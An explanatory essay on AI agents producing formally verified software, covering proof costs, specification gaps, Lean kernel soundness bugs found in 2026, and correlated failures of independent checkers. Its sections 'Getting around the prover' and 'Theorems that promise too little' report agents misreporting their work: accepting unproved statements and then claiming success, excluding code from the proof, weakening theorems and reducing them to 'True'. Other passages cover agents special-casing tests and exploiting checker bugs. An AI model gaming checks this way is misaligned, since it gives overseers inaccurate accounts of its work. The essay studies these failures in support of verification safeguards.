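A correctness proof is a much stronger form of the comparison with a reference implementation used for Bun and LibJS. It would have ruled out the faulty translation in Hassnain's study, whose formula matched the original only for 0 and 1. A proof also removes the reward for special-casing the tests. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the rewritten graphics-chip programs that one test system had accepted. They had Lean check each proof in a fresh copy of the project, so an agent couldn't succeed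 by altering the old function.

For 156 out of 189 small functions, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a faster version that was proved correct. It had one attempt at each function, and a second at the 54 that were not faster after the first. The median speed-up was only about 12%, though a few functions became thousands of times faster.

The researchers also tried the method on 17 real applications. Because these were in C, C++, Go or Rust, agents first had to rewrite them in Lean. The 92 proved improvements made the Lean applications about 12% faster on average, but the Lean applications were still typically around seven times slower than the originals.

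The translation into Lean was the weakest step, because the researchers checked it only by testing. Across a larger set of 40 applications, the Lean versions passed about 88% of the tests that the originals passed. The proofs therefore relate the faster Lean code only to the slower Lean code, not to the program that people were using. Even if the Lean code were fully proved equal to that program, it would repeat the program's mistakes, as any code that matches a reference does.

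### From application to silicon

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes an attempt to cover almost the whole chain described in the first section. In five weeks, one person used consumer subscriptions to direct Claude agents to produce application code, a compiler, a small system for running several tasks at once, and a processor chip design. Most of that time went on proofs in pure mathematics, and the agents built the computer system in the last seven days.

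Lean checked proofs about the compiler, the task system and parts of the chip. No general tool could bring the chip's design files into Lean, so Hickey used an equivalence checker for the later links. This kind of program builds a logical formula whose solutions are cases where two circuits behave differently, then searches for a solution. If there is none, the circuits are equivalent.

In the first version of the chip submitted for manufacture, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from designs that Lean had checked. Agents had written the designs for the rest in an ordinary hardware language. The equivalence checks can show that the manufacturing files match the chip's design, but not that the design is correct.

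No physical chip existed when Hickey reported the results, and the manufacturer expected to deliver one in May 2027. The project is good evidence that one expert can assemble all the links quickly, but it falls well short of a single proof from application to silicon.

### What the proofs cost

| Project | Lines of Lean or Rocq | Time | Recorded human input | Recorded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
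| Axon | 38,188 | 34 days | One supervisor | – |
| CertiCoq step | 7,783 | About 96 hours | Occasional guidance | – |
| CompCert4Lean | 391,963 | About six weeks | 1,071 messages | 83.5 billion |
| SafeJIT | About 485,000 | 29 days | 182 prompts | About 8.5 billion |
| Application to silicon (computer system only) | About 22,000 | 7 days | 37 hours in the last five days | 28 million written in the last five days |

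The line counts are not strictly comparable because some include comments and generated code. More than 90% of the tokens for CompCert4Lean and SafeJIT were text that the models had already read and the provider had stored, which usually costs much less than new text.

For comparison, Ebner cites about 20 person-years for seL4, of which about 11 were spent on the proof and the rest on tools and methods. SafeJIT has about 75 lines of proof for every line of C. That would be far too much for people to write, but much of it is repetitive work that agents can do in parallel. Sixty-eight of Ebner's 182 prompts were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!"

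The added cost of proving a program correct is harder to determine. Hickey could not work out a cost per theorem, because subscriptions aren't priced per request. The project did measure the added cost of verification, but withdrew the figure the same day, when a second run changed it by a factor of 52.

The human hours are also hard to generalize to other teams, because the people involved were experts. Rinard had described credible compilation in 1999, Paraskevopoulou had co-written the proof that Claude used as a template, and Hickey had helped build a proof assistant. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the person who directed their agents as an expert. Few of their interventions were technical, but someone without that background might not have noticed that a theorem lacked an essential part or that the agents were using a poor proof method. A payments company could probably buy the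 same models, but it would still need someone to spot such problems.

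## What a correctness proof leaves out

A proof kernel checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions. Those definitions may describe the processor wrongly, the theorem may promise less than people assume, and parts of the program may have no theorem at all. Researchers have found all these problems in software that agents wrote and proved. (The kernel can also contain errors, which the next section covers.)

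### Code that nobody proved

De Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* how Claude converted zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean with little human guidance. The main theorem about the new version, lean-zip, is that decompressing compressed data always returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Kiran Gopinathan had Claude search lean-zip for bugs in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case evidence of a proof led Claude to stop searching early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105.8 million executions. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but did find two other faults.

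One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens zip archives, which no theorem covered. An archive records the size of each compressed file inside it. Lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the archive, so a tiny archive with an enormous recorded size could crash the program, which is called a denial of service. The ordinary unzip program checks the recorded size first.

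The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime added a small constant to the requested size. If the size was close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to a small number, as the amount does in the payment executor. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and a program could write far past the end of it. No theorem about lean-zip could have exposed this, because the theorems are about Lean code and assume the runtime is correct. Lean's developers fixed the error within days, and *Lean 4.29.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that they also added checks so that similar overflows would stop the program instead of corrupting memory.

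Gopinathan considers the lack of memory errors in lean-zip the remarkable result, but the unproved archive code also had no memory errors of its own. Lean's type system prevents most such errors even without proofs. The fuzzers checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, not for wrong output. The test is therefore good evidence that Lean code is memory-safe, but weaker evidence about what the correctness theorems added.

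Errors in unproved code can do real damage. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries presented as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, an integer overflow caused a number that must never repeat to do so. Cryspen, which develops one of the libraries, acknowledges bugs in unverified parts in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, but says nobody had yet found any in the verified code. Kobeissi disputes this.

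### What random testing found in CompCert

The pattern is older than AI-written proofs. When Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with random programs from Csmith, they put particular effort into CompCert, the C compiler that people had proved correct. They found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in its front end, which nobody had verified. One affected this comparison:

`-1 <= (1 && x)`

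In C, `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always less than it. CompCert's unverified front end treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the compiled program evaluated the comparison as false. The verified part of the compiler had correctly translated the wrong comparison. Partly because of bug reports like this one, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

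Yang and colleagues then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. Regehr later ran two more batches of a million programs each, with the same result. This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, because the same method had found wrong code in every other compiler the team tested.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, 2022) explains that CompCert's theorem applies only if the compiler succeeds in producing a program. The compiler could therefore fail to produce one without violating the theorem. In a reply to Regehr, a CompCert developer wrote that Csmith had found a number of missing cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. Axon's totality theorem rules out this kind of failure.

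Gopinathan compares the lean-zip results with these and concludes, "Verification works where it is applied." This is mostly right, but Csmith also exposed two faults in CompCert's verified part. The compiler produced PowerPC instructions containing numbers too large for the 16 bits available, because its model of the processor left out that limit. The assembler rejected the instructions, so no wrong program resulted.

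Developers can respond to such gaps by staying within what the proof covers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how engineers use CompCert for safety systems in nuclear plants and strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

### The model of the machine

A theorem about compiled code applies to a mathematical model of the processor, which may differ from the real one. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) lists later CompCert bugs caused by such differences. In two cases, the model omitted that an operation overwrites certain registers, so the proof allowed the compiler to keep values there that the real processor would destroy.

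Axon's error with register x18 was similar, except that the missing rule came from macOS, not the processor. Rinard saw no obvious place for such a rule in a model of the hardware. Axon now has an explicit check that prevents compiled programs from using x18 or two registers reserved for the linker.

Axon's model also differs from the real chip in how it rounds. Arm processors have an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds or subtracts a third, rounding only once, at the end. Axon's model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition or subtraction. Suppose a computer kept three significant digits and had to work out 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60:

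| | After multiplying | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Axon's model | 5.61 (rounded from 5.6088) | 0.01 |
| The chip | 5.6088 | 0.0088 |

Real processors keep many more digits, so the difference is usually tiny, but it can matter when two nearly equal numbers cancel out, as they do here. Axon's definition of its source language includes the same extra rounding, so the proof succeeds. The theorem guarantees that the compiled program finishes with the same values as the source program, but the last digits may differ on a real chip.

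The model also includes a few unproved assumptions about floating-point arithmetic, for example that the language and the machine perform it identically. They take up only six lines of Lean, but every proof about Axon's floating-point programs depends on them.

A proof can't show that its own model is wrong. It took a test to find the x18 error, so testing is still useful after a proof is finished, particularly on the hardware and operating system people will use.

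### Requirements missing from the specification

Even with a perfect model, the specification may leave out something important. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports examples from a project in which agents wrote security software, including encryption, secure network connections and a chat program. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, and they used SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs.

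SPARK's prover breaks a proof into obligations, small statements such as "this array index is within range". It proved all 49,280 of them, and Philipp ran 1,600 tests. For most of the software, though, the obligations covered only runtime failures, such as overflows and reads outside an array. Only a few components, including the hash functions and the AES cipher, were proved to compute the right answer.

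The weaker guarantee is still useful. It covers overflow, so it would probably have exposed the payment executor's flaw. But the tests found serious errors in code that had met every obligation.

One error was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and one step packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. It passed the official test examples for that size and failed those for the larger ones. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. It might be more accurate to call the specification incomplete, because the proof covered only run-time failures, not how many bits to pack.

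Another error was in SSH, the protocol that people use to log in to remote computers. Each side creates its encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order:

| | Order of the items |
|---|---|
| The standard | K, H, X, session identifier |
| The agent's code | K, X, H, session identifier |

K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening messages, and X is a letter that identifies the key to create. The agent swapped H and X. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, appeared to work because it didn't use the new keys, but the first encrypted message came out wrong.

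Two copies of the agent's program would have created the same wrong keys and communicated without trouble, so Philipp had to test against a program somebody else had written to find the error. De Moura argues that attempting a proof forces people to make every assumption explicit, so wrong assumptions show up as statements nobody can prove. That works for properties somebody has stated, but here nobody had stated the order of the items, so there was no statement about it to prove.

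Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a prover can read, so that errors like these would make a proof fail. This is a good remedy for encryption and network protocols. It would help less with a company's own rules, such as a payment limit, because the company would still have to write the specification itself.

A specification can also leave out how long a program takes. Encryption code can give the right answer but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which may let an attacker work out the key. Philipp checked for this with measuring tools because the proofs did not cover it. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether agents can build verified software, reports that agents that could choose their own algorithms often picked ones that were easy to reason about. In five cases, one agent proved all 250 required properties this way, but only 201 when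 it had to use the original code. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, replaced a standard method for matching workers to jobs with a simpler search. A program that tried every possible matching would meet a specification that covered only the answer, but for 20 workers and 20 jobs it would have to try about 2.4 quintillion matchings.

Finally, the proofs covered only the SPARK source, which an unverified compiler then turned into a binary. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* warns that a bug introduced during compilation is particularly hard to notice, because neither reading the source nor proving it correct will reveal it.

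### Getting around the prover

Agents can also weaken the check. SPARK has a command that tells the prover to accept a statement without proof. In its first attempt at another encryption method, Philipp's agent used this command on statements it couldn't prove, then reported success. Philipp noticed during a review and added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using the command in this way, but it later excluded many parts of the code from the proof.

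Philipp could not ban exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof, so people still have to review each exclusion. A list of every exclusion and unproved assumption would at least show them where to look.

This resembles the cheating on tests described earlier, and the agent's most likely motive, finishing its task, is also the same. Both methods reduced what the prover had to check without producing a false proof, so a report that every remaining obligation had passed was accurate but misleading.

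### Theorems that promise too little

Lean users face a similar problem. When a proof became difficult, the agent that wrote Axon sometimes left part of it unfinished, added assumptions to the theorem or weakened its conclusion. Rinard says it would also argue that an incomplete proof was acceptable. Axon's finished theorems are fully proved, but Rinard had to push the agent to keep to the original goals.

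Suppose an agent has to prove that the payment executor never approves more than $50,000, or 5,000,000 cents. The theorem should be:

*For every amount a, if the executor approves a, then a ≤ 5,000,000.*

This is false, because the executor stores amounts in 32 bits and approves $42,949,673.96. After many failed attempts, the agent might change it to:

*For every amount a below 4,294,967,296, if the executor approves a, then a ≤ 5,000,000.*

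The new theorem is true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. The added condition excludes exactly the payments that the executor gets wrong, although it looks like a harmless technical detail.

Lean can detect some shortcuts automatically, but not this one:

| What the agent does | Does Lean's list of assumptions reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Leaves part of the proof unfinished | Yes |
| Declares a convenient statement to be an axiom | Yes |
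| Adds a condition to the theorem | No |
| Weakens the theorem's conclusion | No |

A reader can't detect the last two from the list, because the proof is complete but proves something less useful. In an extreme case, agents translating CompCert reduced theorems to "True".

Lean-zip's main theorem also had an extra condition at first, which was that the data had to be smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about 1.07 billion). A plain description of the requirement would not mention this limit (AI Engineer, 2026). According to de Moura, the agent added it because its proof used a counter to limit how many steps the program could take, and it chose a size for which the counter was large enough. De Moura expected such conditions to disappear as the tools improved. By June 2026, a version presented in a Lean talk let the user set the maximum size.

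This limit seems to have been harmless, but the kernel's acceptance of the proof didn't show that. Someone had to notice the condition and find out why it was there.

The lean-zip theorem also doesn't guarantee that compression makes files smaller. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy it if the matching decompressor did the same. The theorem doesn't guarantee that lean-zip can open files from other programs, either. Lean-zip did pass the original library's tests, which is useful evidence on both points but not proof.

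De Moura writes that "A proof cannot be gamed", unlike a set of tests. This is true once somebody has chosen the right theorem and the agent can't change it. If the agent can change the theorem, it can game the result by proving something easier.

### What a person still has to read

Someone has to check that the final theorem and the definitions it uses match what people wanted, because the kernel can't. They usually don't need to read the proof itself. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) explains that once the statement is right, all that matters in principle is that a proof exists. In practice, developers may still care how the proof is organised, because they have to repair it when the program changes.

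Axon gives a good idea of how much reading this involves. Besides the theorems, a reviewer would need to check four parts that no proof covers:

| Part of Axon | Approximate lines | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the source language | 200 | The compiler is proved correct for a slightly different language |
| Model of the processor | 500 | The real chip behaves differently, as with rounding |
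| Parser | 650 | 10 − 3 − 2 is read as 10 − (3 − 2), giving 9 instead of 5 |
| Printer | 580 | The output file contains a different instruction from the one in the proof |

These total about 1,930 lines, or 5% of Axon's Lean code. An expert could probably read them carefully in a few days, but the nearly 31,000 lines of theorems and proofs would take months. The printer is less of a worry than its size suggests, because only about 250 of its lines write out the verified instructions. But printing errors do happen. Monniaux and Six also mention an instruction that CompCert printed incorrectly.

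Rinard scanned the four parts and thought they looked broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously. That is reasonable for a research compiler, but in a compiler that builds payment software it would leave the most important 5% of the code with the least checking.

Agents can help with the review. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes checking programs that agents built and proved, with parsers that no person had read. Independent reviewers looked for concrete examples of failure and found faults in the specifications and trusted code that the original agents' tests had missed. This is good evidence that a separate review is worthwhile. The paper also warns that a verified checker can still print the wrong verdict if the code that prints it is unverified.

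Reviewers should also ask which uses of the program a theorem covers. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses a method in which agents prove that the small programs developers use for fuzzing never crash. Each of these programs calls a library's functions in a particular order, so the theorem may cover only that order. If a proof about the payment executor covered only checking a payment and then sending it, the executor might still fail when somebody changed the amount between the two steps, and reviewers couldn't learn this from a label that said only "verified".

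Once people have agreed on a theorem, they can prevent an agent from changing it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. A person writes the theorem in a separate file that the agent can't alter. Comparator builds the agent's proof in a sandbox, then checks that it proves exactly that theorem and uses only approved axioms. In the payment example, comparator would reject a proof that covered only amounts below 4,294,967,296 cents.

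Comparator doesn't check whether the person wrote the right theorem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents get better at writing code and proofs, the hard part becomes turning an informal request into a precise specification. For example, somebody at the company has to decide whether the $50,000 limit applies to each payment or to a day's total, and whether fees and payments in other currencies count towards it, though a model can suggest answers and write them in Lean.

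## Errors in the programs that check proofs

Comparator can check that an agent is proving the right theorem, but it relies on a proof kernel to check the proof itself. A kernel is an ordinary program and can have bugs. In 2026, people using AI models found many soundness bugs, which let a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement.

### Why one bug is enough

A proof assistant contains a lot of software for finding proofs, and an AI agent can add much more. Nobody has to trust this software, because the kernel checks every proof the software produces. A small kernel gives people less code to get right, but trust in every proof depends on that code.

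Researchers usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving False, a statement that should have no proof and from which any other statement follows. Suppose a bug lets somebody prove that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any amount *a* gives 0 = *a*, which proves that every payment is zero cents and therefore that the payment executor can never approve more than $50,000. The same bug makes it just as easy to prove that the executor can approve more than $50,000.

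A soundness bug rarely invalidates a proof written in good faith, because triggering it usually takes input that nobody would write by accident. Developers can also recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. The greater risk comes from people who want a false theorem accepted, and from agents that keep trying until the kernel accepts something. A careful reader can notice that an agent has weakened a theorem, but an agent that exploits a soundness bug could prove the correct theorem, unchanged, about a program that doesn't satisfy it.

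### From January to July

In January, Hanson (2026) posted a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem to Lean's discussion forum. It gave the kernel a malformed number that was neither greater than a certain value nor less than or equal to it, which is a contradiction. Hanson wasn't sure whether to call this a soundness bug, because the number reached the kernel by a route that ordinary proofs don't use. But Lean listed one standard axiom as the proof's only assumption, so a user who checked the list would have seen nothing wrong.

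Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in Lean 4.32.1 on 22 July 2026. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean checks it, usually to build proofs automatically. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only while running in the same process as the kernel. Such programs already had cruder ways to interfere, so the bug added little to what an attacker could do. It didn't affect comparator, a tool that exports the finished proof and checks it where the author's code can't reach it.

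### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that Lean accepted.

The disproof was wrong, and De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to how the kernel handled nested types. A nested type is defined using itself inside another type, such as a folder that contains a list of folders. The kernel replaces the nested part with a simpler helper type. If the original definition included a parameter that the data never used, that parameter disappeared from the helper type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression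 there could lead to a proof of False. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel.

Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier fuzzed lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July. De Moura's team posted a fix an hour later and released it the same day. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) rates the bug's severity at 6.8 out of 10 and lists every version before the fix as affected.

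Comparator could not stop this attack, as stated in the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026). The flaw was in the proof itself, not in a program running beside the kernel, so it was still there after comparator exported the proof. Comparator then passed the proof to another copy of the official kernel, which had the same bug.

Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independent Lean proof checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. When an expression took a field out of a record, that version didn't confirm that the expression named the right type of record. The disproof put such an expression in the part that the official kernel skipped, so each checker missed the error for a different reason.

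Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the latest version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. If it had, that would suggest a model could pair any published bug in one checker with a new one in another. Anyone who relies on two checkers therefore has to keep both up to date.

### August and September

More bugs soon followed. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list 12 changes related to the kernel's soundness, including the two July fixes. Five corrected definite soundness errors, two of which could get past comparator unless it also used another checker.

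Lean 4.34.0 (2026) closed three more routes to False on 14 September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three using the company's internal models:

| Error | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel's answer to a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda rejected both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent built |
| The kernel answered "no" to a question about a type when it should have rejected the type | Nanoda also accepted the false proof, but another checker, lean4lean, probably would not have |
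| A counter in Lean's runtime could wrap around | Checkers that don't use this runtime were unaffected |

The first of these errors was in how Lean's kernel checks whether two expressions mean the same thing. The check is cautious and sometimes fails to find a match that exists. Suppose it can match A with B and B with C, but not A with C directly. The old kernel grouped expressions it had matched, so after the first two comparisons it would treat A and C as equal. Without those comparisons, it would treat them as different. An attacker could arrange to get each result in a different place, then derive a contradiction. The kernel was still deterministic, but its results depended on the order of comparisons, which its developers had not intended. The new version stores only the exact pairs it has compared.

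The third error resembles the one in the payment executor. Lean's runtime counts how many parts of a program are using each object to determine when to free its memory. The counter had 32 bits, and an attacker with at least 18 GB of free memory could make it wrap around. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. A theorem about Lean code would not normally cover this error or the runtime's array error in the previous section.

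Between 22 July and 14 September, the developers fixed eight soundness errors, counting those outside the kernel itself. There is little reason to think they had found them all. Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that tests Lean proof checkers. Its page *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes a false proof that the official kernel accepted in version 4.28.0 and still accepted in 4.33.0, the release with a dozen kernel changes.

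All three September errors required deliberately constructed input, so they pose little threat to a team checking its own work. They matter much more to a company that accepts a proof from an AI agent without reviewing the code.

### When the compiler supplies the answer

A result can also look like a kernel bug when the kernel has worked correctly. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed Lean apparently accepting a very short proof of the theorem. Anthropic's complete version takes 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits had found the underlying error while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

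Lean usually does a calculation by following the logical definitions step by step, and the kernel checks the result. Because this can be slow, Lean also offers native evaluation, which compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer.

The two methods disagreed about a function that extracts part of a string. Given a request for one byte at an extremely large position, far past the end of the string, the logical definition returned an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. The "proof" used both results to derive that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction.

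Lean adds a result from native evaluation to the proof as an axiom, and the kernel checks only what follows from that axiom. Here the axiom was false, though the steps the kernel checked were valid.

The user can see this reliance on the compiler by asking Lean to list the theorem's axioms. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms, but this one had a fourth, with "native_decide" in its name. According to VulnCheck, the Collatz bug could yield a proof of False with no axioms at all, so the list would not have revealed it. A list with no extra axioms therefore rules out hidden trust in the compiler, but not an error in the kernel.

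Native evaluation requires people to trust much of the software that a proof is supposed to let them stop trusting. The trusted computing base then includes the compiler, its runtime and any function for which a programmer has supplied a separate compiled version. Each compiled version must behave exactly like the logical definition it replaces. A backdoor in the compiler could also produce a false answer.

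People may use native evaluation without noticing. The Lean Language Reference names bv_decide, an automatic procedure for fixed-size numbers that relies on it. A proof about the payment executor's 32-bit amounts could easily use bv_decide. According to the guidance, such established uses are generally trustworthy because the code involved is fixed and the developers have vetted it. Trusting them is reasonable for a team checking its own proofs. If the proof comes from an untrusted agent, the company should require a version without native evaluation, because outside checkers have no access to Lean's compiler and can't confirm those steps.

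After Trail of Bits reported the memory error behind the string problem, the developers proposed a fix in about 90 minutes and merged it about 90 minutes later. They took five days to remove the remaining disagreement between the two definitions. Such quick repairs are reassuring, but they protect only people who install them.

### Checking a proof from a dishonest author

A company that wants to check an agent's proof about its executor should still write the theorem itself and build the proof in a sandbox, as the previous section described. The 2026 bugs add some precautions:

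1. Export the proof and check it outside the sandbox with the official kernel and at least one other. Lean's *Comparator* describes nanoda as an optional second kernel, but after July it would be unwise to leave it out.
2. Use the latest version of every checker.
3. Reject any axiom beyond the standard three.

Since October, Lean has made the first of these much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Its "paranoid" mode uses four additional kernels and a copy of the official kernel designed to stop when its memory is corrupted, because continuing could produce a wrong answer.

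This procedure still relies on the sandbox, on the program that exports and compares the theorems, and on the company having written the right theorem. Adding more kernels doesn't protect against a failure in any of these. If the sandbox fails, for example, the agent's code might be able to replace the checkers.

### More kernels or less in each kernel

De Moura sees the Collatz episode as evidence in favour of independent kernels, because fooling two of them took two distinct bugs and users with the latest version of nanoda were safe. Paulson (2026), who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, arguing that Lean's design puts too much into the kernel.

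For example, Lean's kernel has to implement the rules for nested types directly, while in Isabelle's main version, software outside the kernel constructs such types from a few simpler principles. A mistake in that software would normally make the construction fail, not produce a false theorem. At least four of the 12 changes listed for Lean 4.33.0 involved types defined in terms of themselves, which supports Paulson's argument. But a smaller kernel doesn't guarantee safety, and Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

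Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. In an older design by Robin Milner, the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so there is no need to keep the proof. Paulson compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it won't start when the first one breaks down. In July he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel.

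The official kernel accepted both exploits of September's comparison error. Nanoda rejected them, but it accepted the false proof in the second row of the table. An extra checker is clearly worth running, though these results don't justify treating a proof as almost certainly correct just because two checkers accept it.

Another advantage of stored proofs is that the company can check an AI agent's exported proof without running the agent's code beside its own kernel. Under Milner's design, the company would normally have to run the agent's proof script to recreate the theorem. Avoiding that seems worth the extra storage.

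Lean no longer lacks checkers. In February, Breitner (2026) counted five on the Lean Kernel Arena, including one that was deliberately simple and one still in progress. By late November, the Arena had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. The entries included checkers written in COBOL and in TeX, a typesetting language.

The site tested the 36 entries on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven accepted none, including nanoda and the official kernel from Lean 4.35.0. The other nine each accepted between one and six. These tests are useful, but several come from bugs that people had already found and fixed, so a perfect score is much weaker evidence about undiscovered bugs than about known ones. The entries are also not all independent. Lean4lean, for instance, is a direct adaptation of the official kernel and had the same Collatz bug.

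### Proving the checker correct

Another approach is to prove that the kernel has no soundness bugs. Claude wrote a new Lean kernel, con-leche, and such a proof for it, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be true at once. False is not true in any model, so con-leche should never accept a proof of it.

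The size of the kernel matters less because the proof covers the complicated rules as well as the simple ones. Con-leche checks Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, with 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel, so the proof didn't make it slow.

Relying on con-leche's proof is circular because the official Lean kernel checked it. If that kernel has a soundness bug, it might have accepted a false theorem about con-leche. This is unlikely to have happened by accident, and other kernels can check the same work. The Arena includes con-leche's code and proofs among its tests, and nanoda accepts them. An attacker would need an error that got past all these checkers.

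The proof also doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program, and September's counter error was in that runtime. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron doesn't use Lean's runtime. De Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to appear in Rust's compiler or runtime, so checking a proof with both programs should catch most errors of this kind.

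### The logic underneath

Even a perfect kernel would be useless if the logic it implements contained a contradiction. Con-leche's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the set theory used for its model is consistent.

For many theorems about programs, consistency is all that the logic needs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives the argument for statements that no input or run of a program breaks a rule. Applied to the payment executor, it goes like this:

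1. Suppose Lean's logic proves that the executor never approves more than $50,000, but this is false.
2. Then there is some particular amount above the limit that the executor approves.
3. Running the executor on that amount takes a finite number of steps, and the logic can prove the outcome of each.
4. The logic therefore also proves that the executor approves an amount above $50,000, which contradicts the theorem.

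If the logic is consistent, this can't happen, so the theorem must be true of the executor as Lean models it.

ZFC is the set theory that most mathematicians use as their foundation. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proved a closer match, showing that Lean's logic and this extended ZFC prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The theorem about the executor is a statement of this kind.

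A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore also be a contradiction in a set theory that mathematicians have studied for decades. That is possible, but much less likely than another mistake in a kernel's code, and none of the Lean bugs described here came from the logic.

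## Whether independent checks fail independently

Running a proof through several kernels helps only if they don't all accept the same false proof. A second compiler, rebuilder or code-reviewing model has a similar limitation, because it adds nothing if it shares the first one's fault.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two checks each miss 1% of flaws. The share that gets past both is

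P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Flaws that get past both |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.2% |
| 100% (both miss the same flaws) | 1% |

The middle row can occur even if the two checks are unconnected. Suppose 5% of flaws are hard to find, each check misses a random 20% of those, and both always find the rest. Each check then misses 20% of 5%, or 1% of all flaws. Together they miss 20% of 20% of 5%, or 0.2% of all flaws, which is 20 times the 0.01% expected if their misses were independent.

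*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) credits this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee. Littlewood and Miller later added that two groups who work differently may find different things hard, and their programs can then fail together less often than independence predicts.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

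Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a well-tested reference implementation.

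Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

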